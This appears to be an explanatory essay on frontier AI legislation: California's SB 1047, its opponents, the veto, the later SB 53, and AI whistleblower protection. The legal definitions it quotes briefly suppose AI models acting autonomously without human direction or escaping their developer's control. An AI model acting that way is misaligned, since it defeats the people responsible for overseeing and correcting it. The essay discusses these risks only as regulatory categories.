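# Audits, whistleblower protection and transparency reports as separate parts of frontier AI law

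## The parts of a frontier AI bill, and the 2024 bill that joined them

Frontier AI law consists of statutes that place duties on companies developing the most capable artificial intelligence models. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large property damage. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or might attack a power grid without human direction. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such statutes. Bills in the field usually combine several duties. A single bill may require a company to publish its safety plans, protect employees who raise concerns, pay for outside audits, answer in court for harm and withhold a model too dangerous to release.

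A legislature can take up those duties separately. After one large package failed in 2024, some people argued that its less disputed parts (audits, whistleblower protection and transparency reporting) could win agreement on their own. Judging that argument requires knowing what the package contained and what its opponents objected to.

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, joined these parts in one package. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In between, it went through ten amended versions, according to the bill history on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*), so accounts from the spring of 2024 often don't match the final text. The relevant version is the enrolled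 text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor.

### Which models the bill covered

The laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. SB 1047 used the same threshold for its "covered models", but also required that the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means adjusting it with additional data, also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

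The bill's computing and cost thresholds coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. At any lower price, a developer could pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill because it had spent less than $100 million.

Thresholds of this sort are useful because several of the bill's duties began before training. Nobody can measure at that point what the model will be able to do, but the developer knows roughly how much computing it will buy. A high threshold also spares small firms. Anthropic (2024), a San Francisco AI developer, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill would affect Anthropic and other large laboratories while largely exempting smaller players.

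The weakness of this definition is that a model's size is an imperfect measure of its danger. The bill partly addressed this by requiring California's Government Operations Agency to update the computing thresholds by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, so that the definition tracked models posing a significant risk. But the agency could not change the dollar thresholds, which moved only with inflation, so it could not have brought in a dangerous model that had cost little to build. Later state laws dropped the training-cost threshold and instead based their heaviest duties on a developer's revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year.

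The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; or the same scale of loss from a model that acted with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also included other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

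The parts of the bill fall into three groups: duties to disclose, ways of checking what a company discloses, and duties about conduct or harm. Some parts fit two groups.

### What a developer had to disclose

The central document was the safety and security protocol, an early form of the frontier AI framework found in current statutes. Before training a covered model, the developer had to write down the protections it would use, how it would test the model for the capacity to cause critical harm, when it would shut the model down, and how it could change the protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer then had to publish a copy and send one to the state Attorney General, and do both again within 30 days of any material change. It could redact the protocol only to protect public safety, trade secrets or information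 that other laws make confidential, and the Attorney General could ask for the full version.

In an earlier letter, of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) compared the bill's protocols to frameworks that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had already adopted voluntarily, and noted that 16 companies had committed to publishing such frameworks at a summit in Seoul that May. The bill proposed to make the protocols compulsory and to ban false or materially misleading statements about them. In its August letter, Anthropic pointed out that nothing at the time prevented a company from misleading the public about its own safety plan or test results.

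SB 1047 also required each developer to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of a model's first release and every year after that. The statement had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. This statement was the bill's closest equivalent to a transparency report, the public document on a single model that later laws require at or before release. However, the developer could submit the statement after release and did not have to publish it.

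Incident reports completed the disclosure duties. A developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General of any "artificial intelligence safety incident", an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Four kinds of event qualified:

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- the theft, leak or escape of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model;
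- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm.

The clock started when the developer learned of the incident, or when it learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

### How outsiders could check

The bill required each developer to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor, with access to unredacted material, had to assess the steps the developer had taken to comply, list any breaches, recommend improvements, and examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real authority. The developer had to publish the report with redactions and show the Attorney General the full text on request. The Government Operations Agency had to issue binding rules for these audits, but its deadline was 1 January 2027, so for up to a year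 auditors might have had little guidance beyond the bill's phrase "best practices for auditors".

This was a compliance audit, in which an independent party checks whether a company did what the law and its own safety framework require. It differs from a model evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves. A company with a dangerous model can pass an audit if it ran every test it had promised but the tests were poor, and a company with a harmless model can fail because it skipped a review.

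SB 1047 also called for evaluations, but let developers do their own. Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, though the bill did not require it to let any third party do so.

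In practice, checking compliance would have been hard to separate from assessing risk. The auditor had to judge compliance with the bill's entire main section, which included duties of "reasonable care" and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor can hardly say whether a developer obeyed that ban without forming some view of the risk.

Under the bill's whistleblower protections, developers and their contractors could not stop employees from taking information to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against those who did. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the bill's main section or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protection covered reports of such a risk from any model, including one below the thresholds, even if the employer had broken no law.

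The covered employees included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers whose work concerned critical harm. The developer had to tell its workforce about these rights and run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. It also had to send monthly updates to the person who had used the channel and quarterly reports to officers and directors whom the complaint did not implicate. The section did not protect anyone who took a complaint to a newspaper.

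AI companies' own staff were among those calling for whistleblower protection. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks including human extinction.

The bill would also have created a nine-member state body, the Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint five members: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would choose the other four, two of them academics. The board would approve the regulations and guidance that the Government Operations Agency wrote on the thresholds, on audits and on preventing critical harm, but it could not approve or refuse a model. The March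 draft was more ambitious. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that draft, describes a state entity that would oversee the development of the models themselves.

### Duties about conduct and harm

The remaining parts imposed duties on companies or held them responsible for what happened. Before training, a developer had to put in place cybersecurity strong enough for the risk, taking account of sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the model's training and the operation of every copy under its control. The definition excluded copies on other people's machines, an important limit for any company that publishes its weights. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

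Besides testing the model before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure people could trace the model's actions back to it. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" and required no licence. The developer judged the risk first, and the Attorney General could challenge that judgement in court.

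The bill also set duties for companies that rent out computing, if they operated a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's work. It had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. This was a rule of conduct for cloud companies, though the records might also have revealed a training run that a developer had not disclosed.

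The Attorney General was to enforce the bill. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model, and up to 30 percent for any later violation. For a model just over the $100 million line, those maximums are about $10 million and $30 million. For a violation without such harm or threat, such as failing to publish a protocol, the Attorney General could not seek these penalties but could still ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply. Cloud operators and auditors faced much smaller fines, starting at $50,000.

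A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. This provision connected the parts of the bill, since the protocol a company published for the public would also become evidence in a lawsuit after a disaster.

CalCompute, which belongs to none of these kinds, was a plan for a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that would widen access to computing. It imposed no obligations on developers. A consortium of 14 members had to deliver a design by 1 January 2026, but only if the state budget paid for it.

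### Separable parts and severable parts

A component of a bill is separable if a legislature can enact it alone and it still has an effect. This is a question about drafting, and it arises before the bill becomes law. A severability clause matters only afterwards, in court. Under the clause in the sixth section of SB 1047, if a court held one provision invalid, the others would survive so far as they could have effect without it. The clause could not help the bill past California's governor, who had to sign or veto the whole of it.

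Some parts of SB 1047 are easier to separate than others. CalCompute would work unchanged if the rest of the bill were deleted, and the published protocol would need little more than its definitions and someone to enforce it. Whistleblower protection would lose one of its two grounds, a breach of the bill's main section, but keep the other, an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The audit is the hardest part to separate because the bill defined it as an audit of compliance with the main section. A stand-alone audit law would need a standard from somewhere else, such as another statute or the company's own published commitments.

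### What the opponents objected to

The letters of August 2024 contain two different complaints. One was that California should not regulate these models at all. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. It saw a role for states in subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. It mentioned the bill's safety protocols, the Attorney General's role and the Board of Frontier Models only as examples of a state taking on a federal task, and it did not mention audits or whistleblower protection. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), and that seems fair.

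Others made similar arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, warned Wiener about the bill in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI quoted her as seeing a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California. Meta told Wiener in a letter that the bill could make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. Google also wrote to him with concerns. After the August amendments, members of Congress from California credited the changes in a letter to the Assembly's Speaker but still found substantial problems with the bill's "underlying construct" (House Science Committee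 Democrats, 2024).

Complaints of this sort are hard to tie to any one part of the bill because they apply equally to every part. Someone who thinks Congress should regulate frontier models has the same reason to oppose a state audit law as to oppose SB 1047, so dividing the bill would not address their objection.

Anthropic made the other complaint, section by section. In July it said it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core", the idea that companies should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over the content of its safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that best practice in AI safety was still a subject of original research and that the state might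 well prescribe the wrong thing. It preferred to let companies write their own plans and to hold them liable if a bad plan led to a catastrophe.

Legislators accepted some of this. The table compares the July requests with the enrolled text.

| Part | Kind of duty | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Disclosure | Publish a protocol, with content left to the company | Published protocol, with a list of required contents |
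| Incident reports | Disclosure | 15 days to report | 72 hours to report |
| Whistleblower protection | Checking | Only false statements and breaches of the protocol; no contractors | Any unreasonable risk of critical harm; contractors included |
| State oversight body | Checking | Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Division gone; new board approves an existing agency's rules |
| Test records | Conduct | No demand for fully reproducible tests | Enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests |
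| Customer checks by cloud companies | Conduct | Delete | Kept |
| Enforcement before harm | Conduct | Only for a missing or ignored protocol, false statements, or imminent catastrophe | Large penalties need harm or an imminent threat; injunctions available for any violation |
| Liability after harm | Harm | Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Uniform pricing of computing and models | None of these | Delete | Gone |

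In its August letter, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still considered the whistleblower section too broad and the incident deadline too short. (California's 2025 law, SB 53, allows 15 days, as Anthropic noted when endorsing it.) Anthropic also raised a worry about audits that it had not mentioned in its July letter. A state agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would apply them to vague duties of reasonable care, and this might bring back enforcement before harm occurs. Anthropic was objecting to how the bill set up audits, and in the August letter it also listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable.

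In its letters, Anthropic leaned against a bill that required only disclosure. Its August letter warned that under such a bill, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. Anthropic most wanted to keep liability. It proposed dividing the package differently from the later division that left audits, whistleblower protection and transparency reports on their own.

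These letters should be read with caution. Some came from companies that the bill would have regulated, and a company may find it easier to praise a bill's aims and dispute its jurisdiction than to publicly oppose whistleblower protections. OpenAI's silence on audits and whistleblowers is therefore weak evidence that it would have accepted the bill's provisions on either.

### The votes and the veto

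The bill passed the Senate by 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), though some reports, such as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, give the tally as 41 to 9. The next day the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine over a summer in which legislators narrowed the bill's enforcement. Letters from companies and members of Congress arrived between the two Senate votes, but roll calls do not record why senators voted as they did.

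Newsom (2024) gave his reasons in a message to the Senate on 29 September. He objected mainly to how the bill chose models, and wrote that the key question was whether to regulate by the cost and computing behind a model or by the actual risks of a system. A law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted any framework to rest on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

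He conceded Wiener's point that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and bad actors should face severe, clear and enforceable consequences. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

Audits, whistleblower protection and incident reports do not appear in the message. The Board of Frontier Models appears once, in the opening summary of the bill, without criticism. Supporters of the individual parts could reasonably take only limited comfort from this, because a governor who rejects a whole bill need not go through it section by section, and "stringent standards" is loose enough to include an annual audit.

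Dividing the bill would not by itself resolve Newsom's main objection, which concerned the threshold, because a bill with a single component needs a threshold too. A bill on transparency alone that covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would leave out the same small, specialised models that worried him in SB 1047. California's 2025 law kept the 10^26 threshold.

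## The argument for splitting the bill, October 2024 to June 2025

After the veto, supporters of SB 1047 could try to pass the whole package again, or bring back only the parts that had met less resistance. The argument for bringing back the parts goes roughly like this:

1. Opposition to SB 1047 centred on a few of its parts, mainly liability and the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred.
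2. People who disagree about how dangerous frontier models are can still agree to gather evidence about them.
3. A legislature can therefore pass the parts that produce evidence first, and use what it learns to decide about the rest.

Different people supplied these claims between October 2024 and the summer of 2025, and not all of them were trying to split a bill.

### Where the opposition lay

The August 2024 amendments give some support to the claim that opposition centred on a few parts of the bill. The bill cleared a key committee that month with changes meant to make it more acceptable to Silicon Valley, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, said the changes included looser legal liability and limits on the Attorney General's power to sue before a catastrophe.

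Legislators gave way to Anthropic on enforcement but left the whistleblower section broad, which suggests they felt the most pressure over enforcement. This explanation does not fit OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had objected to state regulation in general.

### Two people who disagreed about SB 1047

Sixteen days after the veto, Dean W. Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank, and Kokotajlo was a former OpenAI researcher who ran the AI Futures Project. They had disagreed about the merits of SB 1047 and wrote in the article that they still did.

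They agreed that no one knew much. Forecasts of AI's effect over the next decade ranged from something like that of word processing to machines more capable than people. A handful of companies were doing the most advanced research and rarely published it. They argued that a public that doesn't know what those companies are building could pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. So people who fear bad regulation and people who fear catastrophe both have a reason to want disclosure.

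Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures:

- A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it had achieved this, and the federal government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- A company would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published documents of this kind.
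- A company would publish its safety cases, meaning its explanations of why its models will follow those principles, or at least why they won't cause a catastrophe. It could redact them, and no regulator would have to approve them.
- The law would protect whistleblowers, with the final text of SB 1047 as the starting point. Ball and Kokotajlo thought its protections for employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks were "reasonably close to the ideal".

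They wrote that each measure would be useful on its own, which supports the case for splitting a bill. But they did not discuss legislative tactics, and they left open whether the measures should be required by law or adopted voluntarily. Their list does not include audits or liability.

The proposal had fewer parts than SB 1047 but went further on disclosure. SB 1047 had allowed an unpublished risk statement after release, while Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to hear about a major new capability while the model was still in development.

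Ball and Kokotajlo's claim about consensus was weaker. They described transparency as "more likely to gain widespread support" than other regulation, but their only evidence was that the two of them agreed. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* described a growing coalition of experts in favour of transparency, and named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio alongside Ball and Kokotajlo. But these were researchers and policy analysts, and a transparency law needs legislators' votes and will face lobbying from the companies that must comply with it.

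Disagreement about risk also does not always lead to agreement about the need for evidence. Evidence is useful to someone whose view it might change, but a person who thinks only Congress should regulate frontier models can be entirely unsure about the risk and still oppose a state transparency law.

The clearest statement that evidence should come first and other rules later was Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, from July 2025. It said that views differed on whether and when AI models might pose catastrophic risks, and that published safety frameworks and system cards (a developer's reports on its individual models) could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. They might decide that it wasn't, and a company has an obvious interest in postponing the costlier rules. In August 2024, however, a letter from Anthropic had leaned against a law that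 required only disclosure.

### The California Report

Newsom wanted a fuller study, and in September 2024 he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to advise on governing generative AI. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and issued the final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill but carefully defended laws that produce evidence.

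Bommasani and colleagues started from the "evidence dilemma", a term used in an international scientific report led by Bengio. Rules based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The evidence was already clear for some harms, such as scams and biased outputs. For others, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of human control, it was growing but incomplete, and experts placed these harms anywhere from a few months to decades away. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended policies that would generate more evidence.

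Some evidence in their own report shows how this might work. To argue that the risk from weapons had grown since the veto, they relied heavily on documents that AI companies had published about their models. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards against weapons misuse. In May it added such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. No law like SB 1047 required the companies to publish these documents, so they could have stopped.

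Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to tell the public more about how they acquire training data, their safety and security practices, their tests before release, and how people use the models afterwards. They drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers. The developers averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for measures to reduce them, and 15 percent for a model's effects in the world. Bommasani and colleagues often preferred publication to confidential reports to the government, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm.

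A developer can disclose only what it knows, so the report also calls for outsiders to examine the models. Thousands of people are willing to look for faults, and they have more varied backgrounds than a company's own staff and don't share its commercial interests. But many companies' terms of service prohibit this research, and a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access to the model or face legal action. The report proposes a "safe harbor", a legal protection for safety research in the public interest. More than 350 researchers and advocates had called for one in March 2024.

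A safe harbour protects people who carry out model evaluations, so it could not replace the annual compliance audit in SB 1047. Respondents to the draft had warned that third-party evaluation was still immature and lacked standards, which may explain some of the caution. Bommasani and colleagues still argued that independent parties should verify developers' claims, and did not consider publication alone enough.

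Bommasani and colleagues mostly set out the options for protecting whistleblowers. Many existing laws protect people who report a breach of the law, but a developer that releases a model in defiance of its own safety policy may not have broken any. They suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of reports, perhaps using the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. They thought covering contractors would strengthen accountability but cost companies more. They chose not to address how the state should enforce these protections or how they would interact with non-disclosure agreements, two questions that matter a great deal to an employee deciding whether to speak.

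The report also recommends a government system for reporting harmful incidents, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, that would initially cover a narrow list of events. Reporting places little burden on developers until something goes wrong. However, some evidence on the reporting of adverse vaccine reactions suggests that compliance can be poor even where reporting is compulsory.

Bommasani and colleagues made no recommendation on whether California should change its liability law, which determines who pays when AI causes harm. They did not explain the omission, so it is not an argument for delaying liability rules. They discussed lawsuits mainly as a cost that a company might reduce by having good safety practices, disclosing them publicly and having them independently verified. As a warning, they cited tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and ended up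 with a settlement that cost an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

The report gives less support for splitting the bill than its list of recommendations suggests. Bommasani and colleagues called their principles "a package" and wrote that transparency is often insufficient without verification. They also used the history of the internet to warn against delay. Researchers were drawing attention to security problems by the 1970s, but policymakers responded to individual incidents, and by the time the internet was a commercial network its weaknesses were hard to remove. A legislature that gathers evidence first risks making it harder to act on that evidence later.

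The working group also considered thresholds, the subject of Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. It advised against basing them on training computation alone and suggested that, if legislators used it at all, it might work best as a first filter to find developers who deserve closer attention.

### SB 53 as it began

Wiener had meanwhile returned with a smaller bill, Senate Bill 53, filed on 7 January 2025. The filed text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), was a single sentence that only declared an intent to pass safeguards for frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the working group's findings. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the first substantive amendment to 27 February. The amendment added whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047.

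AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy of the bill's text from early March, contains no provisions on safety frameworks, transparency reports, audits or limits on release. The bill covered any developer that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing. An employee could report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a "critical risk", or that the developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such a risk.

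The bill defined a critical risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack, serious criminal conduct by a model acting with limited human intervention, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

SB 1047 protected whistleblowers on two grounds. One of them, a breach of the bill's main section, had no equivalent in SB 53, so the drafters replaced it with a company's false statements about risk. This meant a company would be judged against its own statements. The drafters did not fully separate the two bills, because the definition of "employee" still included contractors who worked on "covered models", a term from SB 1047 that the new text never defined.

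Three advocacy groups, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes their reason for treating AI differently from other industries. In an established industry, a safety hazard probably breaks some rule, so ordinary whistleblower law protects the employee who reports it. AI companies were almost unregulated, so an employee might see something dangerous but legal and have no protection for reporting it. The sponsors added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal channels for raising concerns.

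The committee received no timely opposition. It approved the bill by 13 to 0 on 8 April and recommended it for the consent calendar, a list of uncontested bills that a chamber can pass without debate. The full Senate passed the bill by 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan. Its predecessor, SB 1047, had also passed the Senate easily at the same stage in 2024, by 32 to 1, before most of the letters against it arrived.

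Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described SB 53 as a "slimmed down version" of the earlier bill, and in that sense SB 53 put the argument for splitting into practice. Wiener's statement to the committee did not describe it as the first in a series, and he did not split the package completely. The bill still included CalCompute, which placed no duty on developers and could win support for the bill as a whole, including the half that did place duties on them.

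A separate bill, Assembly Bill 1405, dealt with audits. It was before the Assembly that spring and would have created a public register of AI auditors and set minimum standards for their conduct.

### When splitting helps

A simple example with invented numbers shows when splitting a bill works. Suppose a legislature has three equal groups, A, B and C. Each group gives every part of a bill a value and votes for any proposal whose parts add up to more than zero.

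| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | +1 | +1 | +1 | Passes 3 to 0 |
| Whistleblower protection | +1 | +1 | −1 | Passes 2 to 1 |
| Liability | +3 | −4 | −2 | Fails 1 to 2 |
| All three together | +5 | −2 | −2 | Fails 1 to 2 |

Here the package fails because it includes liability. If the legislature votes on each part separately, it enacts two of them and loses nothing, since liability fails either way.

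Now suppose instead that each group cares strongly about one part and mildly dislikes the other two.

| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | +3 | −1 | −1 | Fails 1 to 2 |
| Whistleblower protection | −1 | +3 | −1 | Fails 1 to 2 |
| Liability | −1 | −1 | +3 | Fails 1 to 2 |
| All three together | +1 | +1 | +1 | Passes 3 to 0 |

Each part would fail alone, but the package passes unanimously because each group accepts two things it dislikes to get one it badly wants. This kind of exchange is usually called logrolling. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a well-known defence of it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that a vote on a single issue registers how many people are on each side but not how strongly they feel, and that trading votes lets strength of feeling affect the result.

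Splitting a bill can get more of it enacted only if the whole package would fail and a majority supports at least one of its parts. It therefore depends on concentrated opposition, where most legislators object to some parts and not to others. If a majority opposes each part, whatever its reasons, the separate bills will all fail.

The unanimous package in the second table is also less stable than it looks. Groups A and B don't need C's vote, so they could drop liability, the part C supports, and pass the other two by 2 to 1. Each would gain 2 instead of 1, while C would lose 2.

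California's experience in 2024 doesn't quite match either table, because majorities in both houses passed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it. A governor who dislikes a package overall may still like parts of it, and separate bills let him sign those parts. They also let him veto a part he might have accepted for the sake of the rest.

### What splitting might cost

One objection is that once the popular parts have passed separately, they can no longer help the unpopular ones pass. Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001), a study of omnibus bills in the US Congress, describes how contested measures are attached to a widely supported core. Suppose that group B in the first table values transparency at +4 instead of +1. Its total for the package rises from −2 to +1, and the package passes with liability included. But if the legislature has already passed transparency as a separate bill, B has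 no reason to vote for liability.

Supporters of splitting reply that popular provisions can help an unpopular one pass only if its opponents want them enough to accept it. With the original numbers, B gains 2 from transparency and whistleblower protection and loses 4 from liability, so B would reject the combined bill anyway. In California, however, the objection to splitting is stronger than the veto of SB 1047 suggests. Supporters can cite the veto as proof that the bill contained too much to become law, but the legislature passed it with its duty of reasonable care and its penalties for harm, and a different governor might have signed it.

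Another worry is that legislators will pass a transparency law and consider the problem solved. Bommasani and colleagues give a historical example, though they use it to argue for stronger disclosure. The first American regulation of tobacco, in 1966, required only a line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that wording over stronger warnings, and weak federal rules then displaced tougher efforts by the states. Some scholars call the pursuit of disclosure that changes nothing of substance "transparency washing".

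Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies should disclose information to the public, so that journalists, researchers and campaigners can press for action, and that governments need a concrete plan for using what they learn. This is sensible, but it requires more than a transparency law. No legislature has to act on a worrying report, so the case for passing the evidence-producing parts first depends on someone returning to the rest.

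Splitting the bill may also make each part easier to weaken, because opponents can concentrate on fewer provisions. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* examined correspondence about SB 53 and found that opponents had objected strongly to its early whistleblower provisions, which legislators edited heavily before the bill became law.

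Combined bills can be weakened too. In 2024, critics of the amendments to SB 1047 wrote in Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. They had admired the original version, which included a new state agency and a power to sue negligent companies. Joining the parts therefore did not protect all of them, but it may have protected the whistleblower section. The companies focused much of their effort that year on enforcement and liability, and the whistleblower section reached the governor with contractors still covered.

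## Whistleblower protection, 2025 and 2026

Whistleblower protection was the first of the three components to return after the veto of SB 1047. A whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers for giving certain information to certain people. How useful it is in frontier AI depends on which information it covers. As the sponsors of SB 53 had argued, ordinary whistleblower law protects workers who report broken rules, but an AI model may be dangerous even if no rule has been broken.

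### The gap in general law

Before 2026, whistleblowers at Californian AI companies depended mainly on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which applies to every industry. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, ranks it as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. The section prohibits employers from retaliating against an employee who tells a government agency or a superior about something the employee reasonably believes to be illegal. It doesn't protect contractors, or an employee who thinks a new model could help someone make a pathogen but can't name a law that its release would violate.

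Contracts can silence people too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote the transparency proposal with Dean Ball, left OpenAI in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the company wanted him to promise never to disparage it, which forced him to choose between nearly $2 million in vested equity and his freedom to warn the public. He refused to sign. The law did little to help him, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

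In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. In a passage that LawAI quotes, they wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because those protections dealt with lawbreaking, and many of the dangers they feared were "not yet regulated". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to tolerate public disclosure by employees when other channels had failed.

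That year, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's non-disclosure, severance and non-disparagement agreements, according to his office. Grassley later introduced the main federal bill on the subject.

### Six choices

A legislature that wants to close the gap has to settle six matters:

1. Whom does the law protect? It might cover only safety staff, all employees, or contractors and former workers as well.
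2. What may they report? The options run from breaches of law to dangers of any kind, with or without a minimum size.
3. How sure must they be? Most laws require a reasonable belief, which can turn out to be wrong.
4. To whom may they report? A manager, a regulator, a member of Congress and a journalist are very different recipients.
5. What can they get if the employer retaliates? A worker may want the job back, lost pay, damages or a court order.
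6. Who has to prove why the employer acted?

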